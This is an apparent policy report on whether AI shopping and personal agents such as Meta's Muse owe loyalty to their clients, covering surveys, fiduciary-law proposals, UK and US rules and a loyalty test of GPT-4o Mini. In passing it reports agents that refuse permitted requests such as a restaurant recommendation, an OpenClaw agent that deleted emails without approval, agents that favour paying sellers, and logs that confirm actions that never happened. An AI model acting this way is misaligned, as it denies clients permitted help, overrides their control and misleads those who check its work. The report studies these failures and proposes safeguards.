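
In a video released before these reports, Zuckerberg said Meta had designed Muse "from the ground up for privacy and security" (ABC News, *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent*, 2026). He pointed to a store for passwords and card numbers that Muse can use but not read. Meta also says users can tell Muse to forget things. Neither measure helps a user's friend who has never used Muse and doesn't know that a page about them exists.

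In late November Meta launched Muse in the United Kingdom with eight retail partners, including ASOS, Marks and Spencer and Sainsbury's, according to AiSeek's *Meta brings Muse to the UK* (2026). Users there must still authorise each purchase.

A shop can also influence Muse's choice by limiting its options. Manic (2026), in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*, reports that Walmart decides which of its products Muse can choose from, and that shoppers can't see how Walmart ranks them. Even a perfectly loyal agent could choose only from the products Walmart offered. Publishers can influence what agents read too. A version of Booth's article formatted for AI agents puts sponsored text about the Project Management Institute, a professional body, ahead of the reporting. The text is clearly labeled, but whether the client learns about it depends on the agent.

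### Whether people trust agents with money

Surveys suggest that most people are reluctant to let an agent spend for them. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) cites a Vogue Business survey in which only 31 percent of respondents said they would hand their shopping to an AI agent, even one that understood their taste and knew their past purchases. Just 24 percent trusted chatbots' recommendations and summaries, and 72 percent said they wouldn't share their card details. The survey was about fashion and beauty, where many people enjoy choosing, so they might be more willing to delegate something like an energy bill.

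Adoption figures seem to contradict this. *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (CBS News) reports that Muse was the top app in Apple's App Store two weeks after its launch, ahead of ChatGPT. People used it mainly for shopping, according to *Meta says shopping is Muse's primary use case* (Hutchinson, 2026). Sataua notes that visits to retail websites from AI assistants had already risen by 693 percent in the 2025 holiday season.

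People who visit a shop through a chatbot still make the purchase themselves, and people who download Muse may never let it buy anything. By Azhar's figures, Muse had nearly three million downloads but only about half a million users. More than 95 percent of those users already used Facebook, so they may have been more willing than most people to trust Meta.

The approval step also lets people try Muse without giving up control of their money, because they can ask for a product, look at the total and refuse. This protects them only if they read what they approve. Users who approve every request by reflex are unintentionally letting Muse decide for them.

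The successes that early users describe are easy to check. One got $250 in credit for a delayed flight, and others reported a lower internet bill or the cancellation of a subscription they had forgotten. These results give people good reason to trust Muse with similar tasks, but they are little evidence of how well it would choose insurance. At the start of December 2026, Muse was less than three months old, so no household had yet used it for two annual renewals of the same policy.

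## Legal duties and designs proposed for AI representatives

Companies that offer AI agents rarely accept a legal duty of loyalty to their clients. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none expressly accepted such a duty. The terms typically warn users about errors, tell them not to rely on the product for professional advice and limit the company's liability. Paying for a better plan generally buys more use of the product but no extra legal protection. If the household's provider used similar terms and took a secret commission on a renewal, the parents might struggle to show that anyone had promised them loyalty.

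### Who would owe loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues, writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI in August 2026, propose placing the duty on companies, because software has no legal personality and no assets to pay damages. Both the developer that trains the model and the deployer that offers the agent would become fiduciaries, so the provider and the bank would both owe the household a duty of loyalty.

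The companies would have to disclose any referral fee or other commercial tie that could influence the agent. They could not steer the family towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harmed its interests. They could use information about the father's heart condition to buy travel insurance, but would need informed consent to sell it or train a model on it. The agent would have to ask before taking some high-stakes actions, such as moving the family's savings. The duty would cover only tasks the client had delegated, and Congress would start with regulated fields such as health care and finance.

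A duty on companies doesn't by itself change how a model behaves. Riedl and Desai point out that developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that an agent can seem to meet all three standards while favouring a seller that pays its operator. They also report that OpenAI's published rules of February 2025 ranked the platform's instructions first, the developer's second and the user's third. If the bank tells the agent to prefer one insurer and the parents ask for the best policy, the agent could follow the bank's instruction.

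Riedl and Desai therefore want developers to train models to be loyal as well. In one of their examples, an agent buys a record player from the more expensive of two sellers because that seller campaigns against animal cruelty, which the model has learned to value. Nobody has paid the agent's operator to favor that seller, but the client still pays extra for a cause she didn't choose. A loyal agent would therefore have to set aside its developer's values as well as the developer's profits.

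Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, explains how a company could owe users a fiduciary duty without agreeing to it in writing. The company takes on the duty when it designs an assistant that presents itself as acting for users and invites them to rely on it, even if the terms of service deny the duty. In Lange's view, the duty applies even to a general-purpose assistant once someone has used it for months and entrusted it with personal information.

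Such a company would owe its users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Loyalty forbids it to put its own commercial interests ahead of theirs. Care requires it to find out whether the agent is harming them. Good faith means revising the agent only for purposes that fit the relationship users signed up for. Candour means telling users in advance about important changes, such as a new model.

The duty of care addresses a problem the parents can't solve themselves, because only the provider has enough renewals to compare. Lange would call it a breach if the provider could discover that its agent favours expensive policies but never checks, whatever the cause of the favouritism. Lange acknowledges that a company has to observe its clients more closely to detect such harm, which gives it more power over them.

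Lange also considers a conflict of interest a breach even when nobody has lost money, just as a trustee may not invest trust funds in her own business even if it succeeds. A company must eliminate a conflict if it can, and otherwise stop it from influencing decisions. If it can do neither, it must give up the activity. It can limit the influence, for example, by separating the staff who track subscriptions from those who train the agent. But this may not be enough if the company trains the model on measures of how long clients stay, because the conflict is then part of the training.

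Lawmakers could create duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality by statute, but in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), Marks argues that courts can begin without one. Judges would look at how a company designs and markets its system, how the system presents itself and how people rely on it. They could then hold that the deployer owes these duties and cannot avoid them through its standard contract terms.

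Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would do this, because agency law requires the client to control the agent's actions directly, and clients don't control developers or deployers. Marks instead relies on courts' long-standing practice of recognising some fiduciary relationships from their facts, without first deciding that one side was the other's legal agent. That makes the argument plausible, but each ruling would depend on the facts of one product, so clients could wait years to learn which agents owed them loyalty.

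### Objections and replies

A duty of loyalty is easiest to enforce when one person makes the decision, but several companies control the household's agent. If the parents overpay by $150, each company can blame another, and each may be partly right. If the duty applied to all of them, a developer could be punished for an instruction it never saw, or every company could escape liability because none was fully in control.

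Lange replies that a company's duties depend on what it controls. Whoever sets the training goals owes loyalty in setting them, and whoever handles monitoring and updates owes care and good faith in that work. Companies that share control also share the duties. The bank would therefore be responsible for an instruction to prefer one insurer, and the developer for training that rewarded flattery.

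Even when these duties are settled, someone still has to prove who did what. Genasci Smith and colleagues want agents to carry verifiable credentials that identify the client, the company in control and the limits of the agent's authority. Such credentials could link a purchase to a company, but not to the instruction or training choice that caused it.

Another objection is that an agent loyal only to its client could harm everyone else. It might hide from an insurer that the client's house had flooded twice, or book tables at five restaurants and cancel four of them an hour before dinner.

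Riedl and Desai argue that a client's authority never overrides the law, so a loyal agent must refuse to commit fraud. Agency law also protects the people an agent deals with. A human agent who hides that he is acting for someone else can be personally liable for the deal, and one who exceeds his authority may have to compensate the other side. An AI agent can't pay compensation, but courts might hold its developer liable. Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to disclose whom they represent.

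Their reply works better for fraud than for ordinary bargaining. The household's agent should keep the family's price limit secret without lying, but Anthropic's trouble with Claude Opus 4.7 suggests that training a model to negotiate hard can make it less honest.

Loyalty can also conflict with the client's wishes, for example if the parents skip flood cover to save money. Erickson argues that a fiduciary agent should act as an adviser, not a moral authority. It could warn the parents about the river and then respect their decision, refusing only egregious requests such as illegal ones.

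The best-known criticism of fiduciary duties for technology companies predates today's AI agents. The law professor Jack Balkin had proposed making companies such as Facebook and Google "information fiduciaries", with duties to the users whose data they hold. Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, objected that the directors of these companies already owe loyalty to shareholders. When the most profitable decision harms users, directors would have to betray one group or the other. Khan and Pozen expected Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, to favor shareholders.

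They also doubted that a company could be loyal to people while making money by watching them and selling advertising. Worse, they argued, the fiduciary label might make lawmakers complacent and distract them from stronger action against the companies' power. Pozen (2019), in *Balkanization on Balkinization*, called the proposal "flawed—likely beyond repair".

Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, argues that a company's legal duty to its users would not conflict with its directors' duties to shareholders. Delaware law requires directors to pursue profit within the law. If a statute made a company loyal to its users, directors who knowingly broke that statute could be personally liable, even if the breach raised profits. Financial firms with shareholders already owe duties to their clients, and Tuch finds no sign that courts or the firms see a contradiction. Tuch also considers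 a strong temptation to exploit clients a reason to impose the duty.

Tuch's reply is convincing about what directors may do, but it doesn't remove the temptation. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that clients usually can't see a breach and that each would lose too little to sue. The parents, for example, would be unlikely to hire a lawyer over $150. The paper therefore proposes that regulators enforce the duty as well.

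Lange partly accepts the worry about complacency and proposes fiduciary duties as a supplement to regulation and competition policy. Marks thinks the earlier proposal failed because people don't delegate defined tasks to social networks the way they do to agents.

### Rules in force and a bill in the Senate

British consumer law already applies to companies that use AI agents to deal with customers. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on 9 March 2026, states that a business is responsible for its agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks the law could be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. The guidance explains binding consumer law, but RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* points out that the guidance itself is not legally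 binding.

In one of the regulator's examples, which closely resembles the household's agent, a company uses an AI agent to ask customers what they want and find them the cheapest matching deal. The company should disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranked the results and any links with suppliers. A bank in this position couldn't blame the provider for a misleading search. But the example doesn't forbid links with suppliers, and experiments with human advisers suggest that disclosure often protects clients poorly.

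The US Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI agents by August 2026, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Under its endorsement guidelines, companies should disclose ties that might affect a recommendation's credibility, but it's unclear whether regulators will apply the guidelines to agents. The FTC's 2024 AI cases listed in the Stanford brief concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about its "AI lawyer", and none involved an agent that secretly favoured a seller.

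Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill would impose fiduciary-style duties on consumer agents and, in effect, on their providers. It would also require large online platforms to admit agents that users choose. The bill was before a Senate committee when the firm wrote.

*AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a June draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, would bar an agent from acting in a way that benefits it "to the detriment of the user", causes foreseeable harm or goes against the user's reasonable expectations. No contract or consent could waive these duties, which makes them stricter than those in ordinary agency law. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine, so a secret commission taken from 1,000 households would count as 1,000 violations.

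The draft forbids conduct that benefits the agent, but a secret commission benefits the company that provides the agent. The clauses on foreseeable harm and reasonable expectations would probably still cover the commission, but the draft would be clearer if it named the provider. The draft also defines these agents by their dealings with platforms that have more than 50 million American customers, so an agent that dealt only with small insurers might not be covered.

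Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill doesn't settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. If a client asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a room that costs far more than she expected, the client, the hotel, the booking site or the provider could have to cover the loss.

European lawyers have also drafted model rules for software that makes consumer contracts (European Law Institute, *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). The institute's members adopted them in April 2025. The rules are proposals for lawmakers and have no legal force of their own.

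### Loyalty written into a contract

A provider can accept duties without a new law. Greenwood proposes that providers put specific promises into their contracts, such as never letting a seller's payment influence a recommendation without disclosure. Anyone can then compare the agent's behaviour with those promises. A second document, the authorisation file, lists the client's spending limits, approved sellers and forbidden purchases.

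Some software companies already accept duties like these. When American lawyers share client communications with an outsider, those communications can lose their confidentiality, but a 1961 court decision, *United States v. Kovel*, protects material shared with an agent helping the lawyer. Companies that sell software to law firms therefore often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, within limits. This weakens the claim that no technology company could afford such a role, though law firms can pay more than households can and have lawyers to check the contract.

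Greenwood tested the idea with 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses. GPT-4o Mini, a small older OpenAI model, received a summary of its duties and the client's authorisations, followed by a request. Simple rules checked whether its answer met particular duties, and GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, judged whether the whole answer matched what a loyal agent should have done.

| Check | Scenarios it applied to | Passed |
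|---|---|---|
| Gives the client a chance to confirm | 47 | 47 |
| Doesn't let a seller's payment influence the advice | 3 | 3 |
| Respects a website's machine-readable terms | 4 | 4 |
| Puts the law ahead of company policy | 3 | 3 |
| Deals properly with another fiduciary | 1 | 1 |
| Whole answer, consumer scenarios | 40 | 33 |
| Whole answer, business scenarios | 7 | 7 |

Greenwood attributes all seven failures to excessive caution. The model refused to recommend a restaurant because its approved sellers were Apple and Amazon, although the list restricted only purchases. It also refused to look up the value of a used Honda. An agent this cautious would be loyal in a sense, but the parents would soon go back to doing everything themselves.

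The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The refused restaurant request passed the confirmation check because there was nothing to confirm. Only three scenarios tested whether a seller's payment influenced the model, and a model influenced by such payments a third of the time would still have a 30 percent chance of passing all three.

In another scenario, a loyal agent should have disclosed a 5 percent commission on project-management software. The model refused to help, and the payment check didn't count the case because the scenario's data lacked the marker that triggers the check. The model's response to a request for a television passed even though the model never clearly disclosed its links with sellers.

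The scenarios in Greenwood's test are hand-picked, and the report doesn't measure how much the AI judge's scores vary between runs. The test also leaves out hostile instructions and long relationships, and it uses a bare model instead of a working product with memory and payment tools. Greenwood acknowledges most of these limits and presents the results as a demonstration of the method. A loyalty contract is not enforceable if the provider publishes it but leaves it out of its user agreement.

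### Professional safeguards rebuilt for software

A spending limit is safest when something other than the model enforces it. Greenwood's authorisation file was only text in the model's instructions, which a model can misread or ignore. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a security researcher at Meta who told her agent, built with the open-source software OpenClaw, to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails without her approval. A payment system that rejects any travel booking above $2,000 enforces the limit whatever the model does. In Liu's simulated negotiations, a software guard stopped nearly all unauthorised deals.

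Under separate custody, a company other than the provider would hold the family's money and passwords. Muse's locked store for card numbers limits what a manipulated agent could leak, but it isn't separate custody because Meta supplies both the store and the agent.

Many agents also sign in with the client's own credentials, so the bank or shop can't tell them apart from the client or see the limits of their authority. Temporary credentials that cover a single task would fix this. The technology for granting limited access exists, but authorisation is still optional in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Even perfect limits and custody would not have prevented the $1,400 renewal, which was within the agent's authority and went to a genuine insurer.

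A log could expose that renewal if it included the $1,250 quote the agent turned down. Muse already keeps a record of its actions, and Warner's draft would require agents to keep one in real time and show it to users on request. But a list of actions might contain only the renewal and the payment. Lange wants audit trails to record the basis for a company's decisions too, which would help an investigator learn why the agent preferred certain insurers.

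Logs are also unreliable if the model writes them from memory, since models sometimes confirm things that never happened. The parents would be better off with copies of the actual quotes and a payment record from the bank. They would still have to read these records or have someone else do it.

A second agent from another provider could do that reading. Companies already use agents to supervise other agents. FedEx, for example, divides its agents into managers, auditors and workers, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues. But those agents all work for FedEx, and a client needs a checker whose owner gains nothing from the first agent's choice. The AI auditor in the LH-Deception experiment agreed fairly well with human experts, so such checks can be useful.

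Two agents that share a model may make the same mistakes. Suppose each overlooks a flood exclusion 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will overlook it 1 percent of the time. If half of each agent's errors come from a weakness in a model they share, both will overlook it about 5 percent of the time. Agents from different brands may use the same model, and even different models can learn similar habits from similar training. Greenwood raises the same concern about using one AI model to judge another, but doesn't measure how often their errors coincide.

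The second agent also needs the original facts. If it receives only the first agent's summary of what the family wants, and the first agent never asked about the river, the second agent may approve the same bad policy.

Outside audits could find patterns that no single household would notice. An auditor could give an agent the same insurance request hundreds of times, changing only which insurer pays a commission. The studies of sponsored flights used a similar method, so it works at least on models whose instructions the auditor can control. Auditing a finished product would require the provider's cooperation or many ordinary accounts.

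Warner's draft would let the FTC recognise independent bodies to certify agents. A certifier could not belong to a provider or earn most of its revenue from one. But a certifier that earned a third of its revenue from each of three providers would meet this rule and could still fear losing any of them. The auditors in the Gujarat pollution experiment were more independent, because the plants they checked neither chose nor paid them. Providers also update their models so often that an annual certificate could describe a model that clients no longer use.

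A ban on seller payments would remove the most obvious reason to recommend the $1,400 policy, and it is fairly easy to enforce because nobody has to prove that the advice was bad. Marks proposes fiduciary duties that bar kickbacks. Warner's draft lets providers charge users a fee and doesn't expressly ban commissions, but Davis Wright Tremaine expects its duties to lead companies to charge subscriptions and flat fees. The British and Dutch bans on commissions for human advisers are somewhat encouraging, but the effect of such a ban on AI agents is uncertain.

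A ban on outside payments would not remove the conflict of interest that arises when a company's agent can recommend the company's own products. Amazon's shopping agent, Alexa for Shopping, can recommend products that Amazon sells, and Genasci Smith and colleagues report that users aren't told how it weighs them against alternatives. The ban also wouldn't address models that choose expensive options for wealthy clients when no payment is involved.

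Clients could more credibly threaten to leave an AI agent if they could take its memory of them elsewhere, much as clients of a lawyer can because the lawyer must hand over the file. Lange includes this among the duties of candour, and asks companies to preserve a client's history and make it portable where the technology allows. Warner's draft could help indirectly, because its definition of a large platform includes big AI services, so a client might be able to send a new agent to collect records from the old one. The new agent could access only what the client already could, which might not include the old agent's private notes.

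If the old agent's notes include the parents' mistakes but not the corrections, a transfer would also pass those mistakes to the new agent. A new company could learn from the notes how large a price rise the parents will accept. A safer file would record who said what and when, separate facts such as the father's heart condition from opinions, and let the parents delete entries before anyone else reads them.
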